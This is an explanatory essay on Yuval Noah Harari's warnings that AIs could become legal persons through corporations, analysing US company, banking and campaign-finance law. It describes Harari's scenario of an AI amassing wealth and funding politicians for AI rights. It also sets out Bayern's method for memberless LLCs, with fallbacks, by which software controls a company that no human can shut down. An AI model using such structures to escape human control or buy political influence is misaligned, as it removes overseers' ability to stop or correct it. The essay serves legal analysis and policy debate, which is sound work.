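# Harari's warning that AIs could become legal persons through corporations

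## What has Harari said, and what is a legal person?

Yuval Noah Harari, the Israeli historian who wrote *Sapiens*, has argued that an AI could become a legal person in the United States through a corporation. Once somebody incorporated the AI, it could own property, sue people and give money to politicians without any human making its decisions. In 2024 he said American law already permitted this. By 2026 he was asking governments everywhere to forbid it.

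### Natural persons, legal persons and corporations

In law, a natural person is a human being, while a legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold rights and duties in its own name. Legal persons include humans, corporations and, in a few places, rivers and gods. In *Should AIs be people too?*, an essay for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on risks from AI, Brakel (2026) lists property, a bank account and access to the courts among the usual rights. The duties include paying tax, keeping to contracts and answering for negligence. None of these rights or duties requires a body or a mind. Being human has not always guaranteed the rights, either. Brakel points out that enslaved people had no rights of personhood and that married women in the Netherlands could not own property until 1956.

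Companies became legal persons for practical reasons. Suppose forty people put money into a shipping business. If the business is a legal person, the lease and the loan are the company's, an injured sailor sues the company, and nobody has to redraw the contracts each time an investor sells out. *Yuval Harari called for a global ban on AI legal personhood*, a post by a legal identity specialist in the newsletter Future of Citizenship, describes legal personhood as a way to spread risk across a group, so that one bad decision does not ruin the person who made it. The writer, for example, is president of a condominium board and usually isn't personally liable for decisions such as putting in a new staircase. Brakel dates the modern form to 1602 and the Dutch East India Company, which could own things, make contracts and go to court as a single entity. Many legal systems copied this form.

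The newsletter post contrasts this with the deodand, a much odder medieval practice under which a bale of hay that fell on someone's head could itself be guilty. Blaming a company is very different, because it means blaming a group of humans under a collective name. The post argues that AI, which is not a group of humans, is a poor fit for a status that lawmakers designed for groups, but that the idea deserves proper consideration before anyone dismisses it.

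Humans act on a corporation's behalf. In an ordinary American corporation, the shareholders own the company and elect its directors. The board of directors makes the major decisions and appoints officers, such as a chief executive and a treasurer, who run the business from day to day and sign for the company. One person can fill all of these roles, and in small companies often does. When Alphabet, Google's parent company, buys another firm, its board approves the deal and an officer signs, but the firm then belongs to Alphabet, not to them. So the corporation holds the rights, and people decide how to use them. Harari argues that an AI could replace those people while the company kept its rights.

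Those rights vary from place to place. Built In's *Is AI on Its Way to Gaining Rights?* distinguishes whether a being has legal status from what that status brings. Brakel calls the bundle of corporate rights "thin" and leaves out free speech. But American corporations do have free-speech rights, and Harari relies heavily on *Citizens United*, the Supreme Court's 2010 decision on corporate political spending.

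### AI personhood, AI-run companies and companies without humans

Harari's warnings cover three situations, and he moves between them without saying so. If a trading program made a good deal of money, the situations would differ in whose name was on the bank account and who could close it.

With AI personhood, a legislature or court has made the AI system itself a legal person. The account is in the AI's name, and the AI owns the money, owes tax on it and is the defendant if something goes wrong. *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* (Rhee, 2025) contrasts an AI that a firm holds as property with an AI that is a legal person, which could serve as a director, officer, partner or manager much as a human does now. Rhee has in mind a future AI with self-awareness and agency of its own.

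In an AI-run company, the account belongs to the company, and the AI is software that the company uses. The company is AI-run if the AI makes the decisions, whether or not humans own the shares and hold the offices. For example, a sole owner who approves whatever the AI proposes without reading it has an AI-run company. That owner can still close the account, and a court or tax office can still find the owner.

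A company without humans has no human owner, director or manager (and no human "member", the American legal term for an owner of a limited liability company). The account is again in the company's name and the AI still has no standing of its own, but no human inside the company has the authority to shut anything down.

A parliament could refuse to grant AI personhood and still have thousands of AI-run companies on its register, because the legal person in each case would be the company. It could also grant AI personhood and keep a rule that every company needs a human director. Company law determines whether a company can continue to exist after losing all its humans. Harari is not alone in confusing AI personhood with the personhood of AI-run companies. *Harari Warns of Risks in Milei's Proposal to Grant Legal Personhood* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, describes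 personhood as going to "AI Entities" in the headline and to "AI-managed corporations" in the machine-written summary.

### The claim from 2016 to 2026

The idea goes back at least to *Homo Deus*, Harari's 2016 book about the future of humanity. *No more human rights?* (2016), a September review on the UK Human Rights Blog, quotes the passage. Harari suggested that algorithms might push people out of their jobs and make a small elite of owners extremely rich, or might come to own businesses themselves. Toyota and Argentina have no body or mind, he reasoned, yet both own land and money and appear in court. "We might soon grant similar status to algorithms," he wrote, and such an algorithm might have its own investment fund, free of "the wishes of any human master". This is AI personhood in the strict sense, because the algorithm itself would have to be granted legal status. Harari mentions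 corporations only to show that something without a mind can have that status.

By the autumn of 2024, Harari was presenting the corporation as the way AIs could become legal persons. The journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin interviewed him in front of an audience while he was promoting *Nexus*, his book on information networks and AI. The interview very probably took place on Sunday 8 September 2024. The 92nd Street Y, a New York cultural centre, advertised an evening event for that date, *Yuval Noah Harari in Conversation with Andrew Ross Sorkin*. In The Singju Post's transcript, *We Can Split The Atom But Not Distinguish Truth*, Sorkin wishes the room good evening, and the presidential election is still to come. Asked about a future in which people have relationships only with AIs, Harari answered that people who grow attached to AIs will probably start treating them as conscious and give them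 the legal status of persons, and that in the United States there was "a legal path already open for that".

Harari starts from the fact that American law counts a corporation as a person. Until now, he argues, this was partly make-believe, since executives, lawyers and accountants had to make all the decisions. But "you can incorporate an AI", and the result is a legal person that "doesn't need any human team to run it". In his example, the AI sells its services on TaskRabbit, an online marketplace for odd jobs, invests the earnings on Wall Street and perhaps makes billions because it is very clever. The richest person in the country might then be an AI, and it could give billions to a candidate in exchange for more rights for AIs. Big Think's *Yuval Noah Harari*, a published extract from the conversation, contains the same argument in nearly the same words.

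The weak step in Harari's argument is "incorporate an AI". People incorporate businesses. The filing creates a new legal person, the company, while the AI remains a tool or an asset. Ordinarily, somebody also owns the company's shares. Harari omits both facts and treats an AI-run company as if the AI itself were a legal person. He also starts with emotional attachment, which might well lead people to want rights for AIs, but then describes a route that doesn't depend on anyone's feelings. Even a founder with no opinion about machine consciousness could set up such a company.

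Harari made the argument in its firmest form a few weeks later, on Rich Roll's podcast. In the episode of 28 October, transcribed in The Singju Post's *Our AI Future Is Way Worse Than You Think* (2024), he again starts from consciousness. If AIs can feel, he argues, they have interests that count, perhaps they should vote, and they might outnumber human voters. He then turns to incorporation, bank accounts, the stock exchange and political contributions. "You don't need any new law to make this happen," he said. This claim goes well beyond *Homo Deus*, which suggested only that people might one day grant AIs such a status.

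In the same answer he called the United States "one of the only countries in the world" with such a path, on the ground that corporations there are legal persons with rights. As he put it, that is wrong, because companies are legal persons in most legal systems. The Dutch had the idea in 1602, and Toyota, his own example from 2016, is Japanese. He later said at Davos in January 2026 that "In many countries, corporations are considered legal persons," according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026). He may have been thinking of free speech when he talked to Roll, since he went straight on to *Citizens United*, and a claim about corporate political rights alone would be easier to defend. But if the path is to form a company and let an AI run it, people can at least try it in almost any country that has companies.

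The Davos speech is the best known of these statements. The World Economic Forum's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026) places it at the 2026 annual meeting, though some pages date it to January 2025. Harari compared AIs to immigrants who travel at the speed of light and need no visas, and he asked the leaders in the room: "Will your country recognize the AI immigrants as legal persons?" He was more careful with his terms this time. "AIs are obviously not persons," he said, since they lack a body and a mind, but a legal person only needs to have certain rights and obligations in law. New Zealand has given the status to rivers and India to certain gods. In those cases, as with Alphabet, it was a legal fiction, because human trustees or executives made the decisions. AIs can make their own, and he expected them soon to manage bank accounts, file lawsuits and operate corporations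 with no executives, shareholders or trustees behind them. He had started from consciousness in both 2024 conversations, but he left it out of this argument, which is better without it.

The American part had changed too, though Harari did not remark on it. He asked his listeners to suppose that the United States, in the name of deregulation, grants legal personhood to millions of AIs, which then start millions of companies. He asked whether other countries would keep those companies out, and whether they would open their markets to financial devices too complex for any human to regulate. Those are fair questions, but the supposition is hard to reconcile with his claim to Roll that America needs no new law. If that claim is right, the country has no personhood left to grant, at least where companies are concerned.

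Harari also used "person" in a looser sense. He said that social media bots have operated as "functional persons" for at least a decade, and that leaders who dislike this should have acted ten years ago. The term describes how bots behave and how people respond to them. No court or legislature gave the bots any legal status, so the example works better as a warning about delay than as a legal precedent.

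Harari ended the speech by asking leaders who opposed recognition "how are you going to stop that". In a separate Davos conversation that included Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, Harari called for a global ban on AI legal personhood, according to Future of Citizenship. The presenter of HitRecord's short video *Should AI Have Legal Personhood?* reads aloud an undated statement that takes the same position. The presenter also refers viewers to *AI Agents Are Here: Leaders Need a Plan*, a brief from Sapienship, the organisation that Harari co-founded. According to the statement, companies already have legal personhood, but "corporations still have humans on their boards" and do not act independently. It warns that AI agents with the same status would buy property, donate to politicians and file lawsuits at enormous speed with no human supervising them, and concludes that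 "AI should not be granted legal personhood".

Harari's statement is a clear enough case against AI personhood, but it conflicts with his 2024 version. He told Sorkin then that an incorporated AI needs no human team, but in the statement he treats corporations as tolerable because humans sit on their boards. Both claims could be true if human boards are customary but not legally required. In that case, a ban on AI personhood would not protect the custom.

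*Yuval Noah Harari on Donald Trump's Core Delusion* (Klein and Harari, 2026), an interview published by *The New York Times* on 26 May 2026, covers the remedy at more length. Harari proposed "a ban on A.I. personhood", which he said would not stop anyone developing the technology, and later "a law that clearly states no A.I. persons". In a single answer, he gave letting AIs open bank accounts or manage companies by themselves as examples of what recognition would involve, and predicted "companies without humans", whose chief executives would never sleep or go on holiday. Brakel quotes an undated remark in which Harari explicitly connects the two, saying that a country that allows legal personhood for AI could get "corporations without humans". A country could also get them by relaxing its company law without changing the legal status of AIs.

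Harari made two other new points in the Klein interview. He imagined Qatar, which has plenty of money and energy but few citizens, welcoming millions of AIs as taxpayers. Their companies would trade all over the world, so a country with a ban at home would still have to decide what to do about them. He also said that the companies building AI are pushing "very, very hard" for AI personhood by establishing it in practice and avoiding an open fight in Congress. He named no company or lobbying campaign. His example was again social media, where nobody is liable for a bot that passes as a human. This is evidence of a gap in liability, but it is rather weak support for the claim that anyone wants AIs to be persons.

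Within two weeks, on 7 June 2026, Argentina's president, Javier Milei, announced in the *Financial Times* a new legal category for non-human companies. Harari replied in the same newspaper on 8 June, according to Full of Noises' *Sounding Off*. His article was titled *We must not grant AI agents legal personhood*, and *The Personhood Predicament* (Forrest and Caravello) lists it among its sources. In the Italian translation, *Se l'intelligenza artificiale guida le aziende*, Harari (2026) recalls his January warning that governments might one day recognise AI models as legal persons, and admits that he had not expected the day to come within months. By his own account of the plan, however, the new legal persons are companies, which could have human shareholders but would not need them. The AIs running these companies would have no more legal status than before.

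A statute barring AIs from becoming legal persons would prevent what *Homo Deus* described. It would not prevent what Harari described to Sorkin and Roll, in which the legal person is a corporation formed under existing law. It would cover companies of the Argentine kind only if its drafters defined them as AIs. To stop such companies, a legislature would need a different rule, specifying which humans a company must have and what they must be able to do.

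## Can an AI control an American company under present law?

Harari told Rich Roll that an AI could become a legal person through a company without any new law. An AI can already control a company in the sense of making its decisions. But it cannot sit on a corporation's board, and nobody knows for certain whether a company can continue with no humans in it. Americans form companies under state law, so the answer varies somewhat by state, but it varies much more between corporations and limited liability companies (LLCs).

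### Corporations need human directors

Many of the largest American companies are Delaware corporations. Section 141(b) of the Delaware Code requires each member of a corporation's board to be "a natural person". This excludes AIs and also other companies, so an AI cannot get around the rule by acting through an LLC that sits on the board. California and Nevada have the same rule, according to *Why Your Next Director Might Not Be An LLC*, and Nevada's directors must also be at least 18. The Model Business Corporation Act, a template that many states follow, requires "one or more individuals", meaning human beings. Daeenabi, who favors letting corporations appoint AI directors, accepts that legislatures would have to change the law first.

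The rule governs who can sit on the board, but leaves directors much freedom in how they run the business. Section 141(a) requires only that the business be managed "by or under the direction of" the board. A board can delegate almost all of its authority to committees of directors, as Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 141* explains. Nothing in section 141 prevents the board from letting a program set prices, choose suppliers or place trades.

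*Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) explains that owners have relied on human managers until now because nobody can write down in advance how to respond to every situation, such as a rumour that a supplier is on bad terms with its workforce. Owners have less need to give managers discretion where a machine can compute the right decision. Fagan expects managers to become more like trustees, who protect the property while the business runs itself, but says that no corporation has yet eliminated managerial discretion, because circumstances change in ways that nobody foresees. This is a good objection to running a company on fixed rules, but a weaker one to using an AI agent that can respond to surprises, which is the kind Harari has in mind.

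Directors who delegate still have a duty of oversight. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that they must inform themselves about the company and maintain systems that report serious risks to the board. It cites *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), in which Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder's lawsuit go ahead against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, after contaminated ice cream killed three people. The shareholder alleged that the board had no system for monitoring food safety. Directors who handed the business to an AI and never checked on it would risk a similar lawsuit.

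But the duty requires directors to have a way of hearing about trouble, not a human decision on every transaction. A careful board could meet it and still leave nearly all business decisions to an AI. Directors owe the duty to the corporation, and when they neglect it, the people who sue on its behalf are usually shareholders. If one person is the only shareholder and the only director, there may be nobody with a reason to sue.

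### Bayern's company without members

The people who set up an LLC have much more freedom to choose how it is run and who makes its decisions. They set these rules in a contract called the operating agreement, and Delaware's policy is to give "the maximum effect to the principle of freedom of contract". Rhee notes that any kind of legal person can manage a noncorporate firm, so one company can manage another. An AI still can't be a manager, because it isn't a legal person. Bayern (2014), a law professor at Florida State University, suggested getting around this by not appointing the AI to any position.

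Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out the method in four steps:

1. A founder forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder has the LLC adopt an operating agreement under which it will act as an autonomous system determines.
3. The founder transfers to the LLC any hardware and intellectual property that the system depends on.
4. The founder withdraws, which leaves the LLC with no members.

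If the AI then decides to rent a server, the operating agreement makes that the LLC's decision, and the LLC is the customer. The system can be simple. Bayern's examples include a program that brokers cloud storage, and Yampolskiy (2018) observes in *Human Indignity* that "a few 'if' statements" would be enough. The system would need some way to hire a lawyer, because a company that fails to answer a lawsuit can lose by default, but the founder could put one on retainer before leaving.

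In Bayern's account, an LLC gives an AI only "a very close surrogate" for legal personhood. His abstract for *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2017) begins by stating that autonomous systems "are not legal persons under current law", and he sets constitutional rights aside altogether. LoPucki goes further in *Algorithmic Entities*, crediting Bayern with showing that anyone can "confer legal personhood" on an algorithm.

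The fourth step is a problem because an LLC without members normally dissolves after a set period. The Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, another template for state law, sets that period at 90 consecutive days. New York allows 180 days "or such other period" as the operating agreement provides, according to *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* (Bayern, 2019). This raises the question of whether a founder could specify a period of a thousand years.

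An AI can probably control a company under the uniform act. Some of the act's rules are mandatory, but many are defaults that an operating agreement can override. The drafters' official comment lists only court orders and administrative action by the state as mandatory grounds for dissolution, so the 90-day limit is a default, as Bayern argues. The case is harder to make in New York, where the period exists to give the last member's representative time to bring in a successor. A founder who set it at a thousand years would be using a provision for finding new members to avoid ever having any. Virginia looks easiest because, on Bayern's reading, its statute lets people form an LLC without members and sets no default deadline for replacing the last member.

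An LLC continues to exist after it dissolves because it has to wind up its affairs, which means selling what it owns and paying its debts. During that time it can still sue and be sued. Winding up can take years, and people who aren't members can handle it. If a founder forgot to change the 90-day limit before leaving, the LLC would still exist on the 91st day, but its only remaining business would be to close down.

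### Would a court accept it?

Scherer (2018), in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*, argued that courts would not accept an LLC controlled by software alone. New York's statute defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons", so he concluded that "an LLC ceases to be an LLC once it becomes memberless" (quoted in Bayern). He also argued that the uniform act allows only members and managers to run an LLC. New York's statute refers to a manager as "him or her", which he took as a sign that the legislators had humans in mind. More broadly, courts avoid reading statutes in ways that lead to absurd results, and Scherer thought a company consisting only of software would be absurd.

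Bayern has the better argument about the wording. The New York definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires", and a later section of the same statute describes when an LLC with no members survives. If an LLC can go 180 days without members under that definition, it is hard to see how the definition could set the maximum. The uniform act defines a member-managed LLC as any LLC that isn't manager-managed, so a company with neither members nor managers still fits. The argument from pronouns also seems weak, because companies have managed other companies for decades.

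Bayern is less convincing on precedent. Lawyers already form "shelf" LLCs, which have no members until a client needs one, and he treats these as evidence that legislators have accepted companies without members. But a shelf LLC is meant to gain members later, whereas Bayern's company is meant never to have one again. He acknowledges the difference and replies that most of Scherer's textual arguments would rule out both. He may be right, but a judge could easily allow shelf LLCs and still find a permanently memberless company absurd.

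Bayern addresses the charge of absurdity by considering how the question would reach a judge. Suppose an LLC controlled by a robot buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours discover that a robot controls the owner, and they sue. Bayern asks whether the seller would get the house back and also keep the money if the court declared the LLC dissolved. He doubts that the neighbours would have any claim, since nobody has wronged them. This is a good reply to people who merely dislike having a robot next door, but it relies on an example in which the robot has done nothing wrong. If the LLC had cheated the seller, the seller would have a real grievance, and the court would have every reason to look for a human who could pay, starting with the founder.

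No American court appears to have decided this question. Bayern cites no ruling on an LLC whose members had left it under the control of software, and both he and Scherer are predicting what judges would do. Bayern needs only one state's courts to agree with him, because courts elsewhere generally apply the law of the state where a company was formed to its internal affairs.

He also has two fallbacks in case they all refuse. In the first, the founder forms two LLCs, makes each a member of the other and then leaves both. Each company still has a member, so the 90 days never start, but neither has a human member. Delaware's corporation law removes the voting rights of shares held in a circle like this, but LLC statutes typically have no such rule.

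The other fallback keeps human members but makes them powerless. Bayern imagines 1,000 strangers, each paid a small sum to join. The operating agreement requires 990 of them to approve any new decision, and 20 are paid more to always vote no. Four supporters of the project would work nearly as well if the agreement required their unanimous consent before anyone could interfere with the algorithm. Both arrangements are legally much less doubtful than a company with no human members.

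### The same AI in two companies

Suppose Ruth has an AI that buys unused cloud storage and resells it. She forms a Delaware corporation, owns all the shares and is the only director. The AI finds customers, sets prices and drafts contracts. Ruth reads a monthly report and signs whatever needs a signature.

This company is lawful in form from its first day, since Ruth is a natural person and the board is therefore valid. The AI already makes practically all the decisions, but it has no security because Ruth can switch it off, sell the business or spend the profits.

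Now suppose that she uses an LLC instead, follows Bayern's four steps and removes the 90-day limit in the operating agreement. The AI does the same work, but nobody inside the company can now dismiss it or take the money. This arrangement depends on an untested reading of the statute. If a court rejected that reading, the LLC would have been in dissolution since the 91st day. The state could also dissolve the LLC for something as minor as a missed annual report, and no operating agreement can prevent that.

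Ruth could combine the two. An LLC can own shares, so her LLC without members could own the whole corporation and elect a human director, who would draw a salary and approve what the AI proposed. The board would comply with section 141(b), but the AI would control the company that could remove the director. The natural-person rule would still ensure that there was a human who could sign documents and be sued, but that person would not be in charge.

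### State laws on AI personhood

AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* lists four states that have banned AI personhood: Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. None of these bans would clearly stop either of Ruth's companies.

Idaho's 2022 law, reproduced in Idaho Pressbooks' *Idaho Legislation*, denies personhood to artificial intelligence, environmental elements, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects, but Ruth's AI was never a person. A second sentence preserves the legal status of corporations and other business entities that Idaho recognised before 1 July 2022. The ban does not cover newer companies either, though the puzzling date might seem to leave them less secure.

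Utah's version, Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024), is broader. No governmental entity may grant legal personhood to an AI "nor recognize legal personhood in" one. The definition in Emerging Technology Observatory's *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)* includes the rights and obligations of "a person other than an individual", so the state could not give an AI a status like a corporation's either. An opponent of Bayern's method might argue that a Utah court would be recognising the AI as a legal person if it enforced the contracts of an LLC that contained only the AI. This is probably the best argument these laws offer against a company without humans, but it is a stretch, because the party to the contract is the LLC. The argument would not apply to Ruth's corporation, because Ruth is on the board.

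North Dakota's ban on legal personhood for AI became law in April 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *US States Target AI With a Medley of Regulatory Measures* (2023). Its sponsor, Cole Christensen, spoke of protecting the rights of human beings. AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) reports that Tennessee's governor signed a ban in 2026, but The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) still listed the bill as pending in late June. The Tennessee measure excludes AI from the legal definition of "natural person", according to AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026). That would stop a company from passing an AI off as a human director, but a company that has a human director would not need to do so.

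The bans do not address company law, partly because AI was often not their main subject. Utah's list also covers weather, plants and astronomical objects, and bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri copy it. The Regulatory Review recounts that Washington's bill appeared three months after Everett voters gave the Snohomish River legal rights. The sponsor of Oklahoma's bill, which the House passed by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, did have companies in mind, but worried that they would shift "accidents onto the AI". Ruth's corporation does not do this, since it remains the defendant.

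Some newer bills deal with companies directly. Ohio's House Bill 469 would bar an AI from serving as an "officer, director, manager, or similar role" in any legal entity and void any such appointment. Bills in Missouri and Wisconsin would also bar AIs from corporate office. The Ohio bill was in committee in the spring of 2026, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469*. It might well apply to an Ohio LLC like Bayern's, because a court could decide that an agreement to do whatever an AI determines gives the AI a "similar role". Even under that reading, Ruth's corporation would probably be allowed, because she is the director and its AI has no title.

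Wyoming, by contrast, lets a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) register as an LLC if its founding document identifies it as a DAO, according to Brooklyn Law School's *BLIP Clinic Explores Law in the Age of AI* (2025). A DAO is a group whose members pool money or make decisions through programs on a blockchain. The Wyoming bill had a category of "algorithmically managed" DAOs, but *Wyoming’s Legal DAO-saster* criticizes the drafters for never defining algorithmic management and merely contrasting it with management by members.

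*Autonomous Corporate Personhood* (Reyes, 2021) reports that several states besides Wyoming have adapted their business law to companies operated entirely through code. These laws help AI-run companies by making it easier to admit openly that a program runs them, but they do not make the program a legal person. The Brooklyn clinic has explored whether an AI could be a DAO's managing member or hold a membership interest, but it did so under a model of AI personhood, which Bayern's method does not require.

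### AI-run companies in practice

The projects that lawyers describe are more cautious than Bayern's. Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, proposes that an AI operate through a company with a limited purpose, owned by a holding company under human control. A pilot using limited companies in the European Union was under development in 2026. Fagan mentions International Holding Company, a large firm in the United Arab Emirates that has experimented with an AI observer on its board. An observer has no vote, so a Delaware firm could do the same without violating section 141(b).

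The AI-run companies that already exist would be hard to count, because operating agreements are private and, under the uniform act, an LLC files only basic details such as its name, address and an agent to receive legal papers. A corporation like Ruth's would look on the register like any other one-person business. Blycha and colleagues believe that AI agents are now at work inside most organisations without official approval, often without the directors' knowledge, but they cite no survey. If they are even partly right, some companies may be handing decisions to AI a few at a time, with a full human board in place and no lawyer involved.

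## Could such a company own property, sue and give money to politicians?

An AI-run company has the same powers as any other company, because the law gives them to the company regardless of who makes its decisions. As Harari says, it could own property and sue, though it would need some human help with both. He is wrong that it could give money to any politician it chose. A corporation may not give to a candidate for Congress or the presidency, and an LLC may give at most a small amount, but either may spend unlimited amounts on getting that candidate elected.

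### Property, bank accounts and lawsuits

State statutes list what a corporation can do. The list in the Hawaii Legislature's *Relating to the Powers of Artificial Persons* (2026) includes owning land, holding shares in other companies, borrowing, lending and investing. If Ruth's cloud storage corporation buys a warehouse, the corporation holds the title, even if the AI chose the building and Ruth never saw it.

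A corporation must name a human to open a bank account. A 2016 rule from the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury, requires banks to identify the "beneficial owners" of companies that open accounts. These must be natural persons, as America's Credit Unions' *FinCEN Streamlines Customer Due Diligence Requirements* explains. The bank asks who owns 25% or more of the company. There may be no such owner, but the company must still name one individual with significant responsibility for running it. Banks collect each person's name, address, date of birth and Social Security number or equivalent, according to the law firm Troutman (2026).

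Until FinCEN relaxed the rule on 13 February 2026, banks had to repeat the check for every new account. Orrick's *FinCEN grants 'exceptive relief' from certain customer due diligence requirements* (2026) reports that they now have to do it only when a company first opens an account, when something casts doubt on the information they hold, or when their own risk procedures require it. If Ruth opened an account for her LLC and then withdrew from the company, as Bayern suggests, a bank that didn't know she had left could open a second account without repeating the check. If the bank found out, it would have to ask who now runs the LLC, and the LLC would have no human to name.

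The rule does not require the named person to approve payments, so Ruth can give her details once and let the AI make every transfer. A company without humans could hire a manager to satisfy the bank, but somebody would have to arrange that before the company had an account to pay the manager.

A corporation can sue in its own name, but in federal court it must appear through a licensed lawyer, so a company run by an AI would still need a human to sue there. The Supreme Court restated this old rule about lawyers in *Rowland v. California Men's Colony* (1993). In that case, a council of prisoners wanted to sue over the loss of free tobacco for inmates without money, and it asked for a waiver of the court fees. The justices held that only natural persons can get that waiver.

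An AI can research a case and draft the complaint, but a lawyer has to sign it, certifying that they have made reasonable inquiries and that the claims have a proper basis. Judges have fined lawyers who signed AI-written briefs that cited invented cases. The signature requirement makes it harder to file lawsuits at the speed Harari fears, though a rich company could hire many lawyers. Brakel expects AIs with free-speech rights to challenge even modest safeguards, such as labels on AI-generated content. He is writing about AI personhood, but an AI-run company that publishes such content could hire a lawyer and bring that case now.

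### What *Citizens United* decided

Citizens United concerned independent expenditures, not campaign contributions. Harari told Rich Roll that the right to make political contributions was "the main reason behind Citizens United". Lawyers have made the same mistake. Scherer (2016), for example, wrote in *If AI Systems Can Be "Persons," What Rights Should They Have?* that the case established a corporate right to political expression through campaign contributions.

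A contribution is money given to a candidate, party or political committee. An independent expenditure is money spent on advocating a candidate's election or defeat without coordinating with any candidate or party. If a company gives a Senate candidate $3,500, it has made a contribution. If it buys a television advert urging people to vote for her, and does not consult her campaign, it has made an independent expenditure. If her campaign manager helps to write the advert, the law treats the cost as a contribution.

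Citizens United, a conservative nonprofit corporation, had made a film attacking Hillary Clinton and wanted to offer it on demand during the 2008 primaries. Federal law barred corporations from paying for this out of their general funds. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down that ban 5–4. It held that political speech keeps its protection when the speaker is a corporation, and that independent spending does not corrupt candidates because the candidates have not arranged it. A corporation can therefore spend, for example, $10 million to defeat a candidate, a case that Political Wire's *Montana Tests a Novel Way Around Citizens United* (2026) quotes from CNBC.

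The ban on corporate contributions stayed in force. The U.S. Code's *Contributions or expenditures by national banks, corporations, or labor organizations* (section 30118 of title 52) bars "any corporation whatever" from contributing in federal elections. Its text still prohibits expenditures too, because Congress never deleted the words that the Court had made unenforceable. Directors and officers may not consent to an illegal contribution. If Ruth's corporation gave a Senate candidate a single dollar, it would break the law, and so would Ruth if she had agreed to it.

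A corporation may set up a political action committee (PAC) and pay its running costs. The PAC can give to candidates only from voluntary donations. The company may seek these mainly from its shareholders, its salaried managers and professionals, and their families. The statute defines these staff as "individuals". A company without humans could set up a PAC but would have nobody to ask for donations.

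### Super PACs

Two months after *Citizens United*, a federal appeals court in Washington decided *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*. The judges reasoned that if independent spending can't corrupt candidates, neither can gifts to a group that only spends independently, so the government may not limit those gifts. This produced the super PAC, a committee that does only independent spending and can accept donations of any size. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces these laws, lets corporations donate too, so an AI-run company could give a super PAC $400 million in one payment.

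Super PACs must disclose their donors. A company can avoid being named by giving to a nonprofit, which then gives to the super PAC and is listed as the donor, as TriplePundit's *Montana, Michigan and More U.S. States Vote to Kick Big Money Out* (2026) explains. Even a company that gave openly would not have to disclose that an AI runs it.

Some companies can't use this route. Federal contractors may not give to anyone "for any political purpose", so Ruth's corporation couldn't use it if it sold storage to the army. The U.S. Code's *Contributions and donations by foreign nationals* bars foreign nationals, including companies formed abroad, from making contributions or independent expenditures. An AI has no nationality in law, although Harari calls AIs immigrants. An American company run by an AI from abroad would not be foreign for that reason alone. The rule would still apply to any foreigner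 who told the AI how to spend the money.

### Gifts from an LLC without members

The rules on political contributions by an LLC depend on how it is taxed, according to the FEC's *Partnership and LLC contributions*. If it has chosen corporate taxation, the FEC treats it as a corporation, which can fund super PACs but can't give to federal candidates. Otherwise, the FEC generally treats an LLC with several members as a partnership. It can then give a candidate up to $3,500 per election, and each member's share also counts against that member's personal limit. In the FEC's example, a partnership of four gives $1,000, and $300 of it counts against the limit of the partner with a 30% share of the profits. If a single human owns the LLC, the whole gift counts as that person's.

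The LLC must tell the recipient how to divide the gift among its members and affirm that it is eligible to give. For years many LLCs avoided this when they gave to super PACs. *Federal Election Commission Warns of Increased Scrutiny for LLC Contributions* (Brown, 2022) describes LLCs as an important source of large donations, which often appeared under the LLC's name alone. In April 2022 four of the six commissioners stated that super PACs must follow the attribution rule too, according to LobbyComply's *Super PACs Must Report LLC Attributions* (2022).

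Bayern's LLC has no members, so it can't attribute a donation to anyone, and a careful campaign treasurer would return the money. His fallback of two LLCs that own each other has the same problem, because tracing the donation through their owners would never lead to a human. The version with 1,000 powerless members could attribute the donation to them, but the LLC as a whole could still give only $3,500 to each candidate per election.

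The founder can avoid most of this by choosing corporate taxation before leaving, so the attribution rule would probably stop only a founder who failed to make that choice. The LLC could then not give a candidate $3,500, but it could give a super PAC any amount. The FEC's *Commission adopts sample donor response form for contributions by LLCs* (2025) confirms that LLCs taxed as corporations may do this.

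### State elections and the measures of 2026

Harari's claim about contributions is more accurate for state elections, which the federal ban on corporate contributions does not cover. Many states ban or cap corporate gifts to candidates for state office, but some, including Virginia and Utah, have long allowed them without limit. State legislatures also write company law. In Virginia, where Bayern thinks it is easiest to form an LLC without members, such a company might be able to give directly to the legislators who could change that law.

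The Supreme Court loosened federal campaign finance law again on 30 June 2026, when it struck down the limits on what parties can spend in coordination with their own candidates in *NRSC v. FEC*. The ruling does not affect the limits on corporate PACs or companies' ability to give to outside groups, according to Covington's *Supreme Court Decision in National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026). But according to the FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026), the Court rejected "undue influence" as a reason for limiting political money and accepted only the prevention of quid pro quo corruption (contributions in exchange for official action) or its appearance. A law against AI-run companies spending billions on elections would therefore be hard to defend on the ground that they had become too influential.

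Two states tried a different approach in 2026. Under Hawaii's Act 11, signed in May, companies have only the powers the state gives them, and from 1 July 2027 these will not include spending on elections. The act covers corporations and LLCs, including those from other states that spend on Hawaii's elections. If the courts strike down the part about out-of-state companies, the whole act lapses, presumably so that Hawaii's own companies won't be the only ones barred from spending.

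Montana's voters approved a similar measure, Initiative 194, by 65% to 34% in November. Mabie (2026), in *After win at the ballot box, The Montana Plan draws legal challenge*, reports that it covers local, state and federal elections and takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a court blocks it. Both states' measures still let individuals spend their own money.

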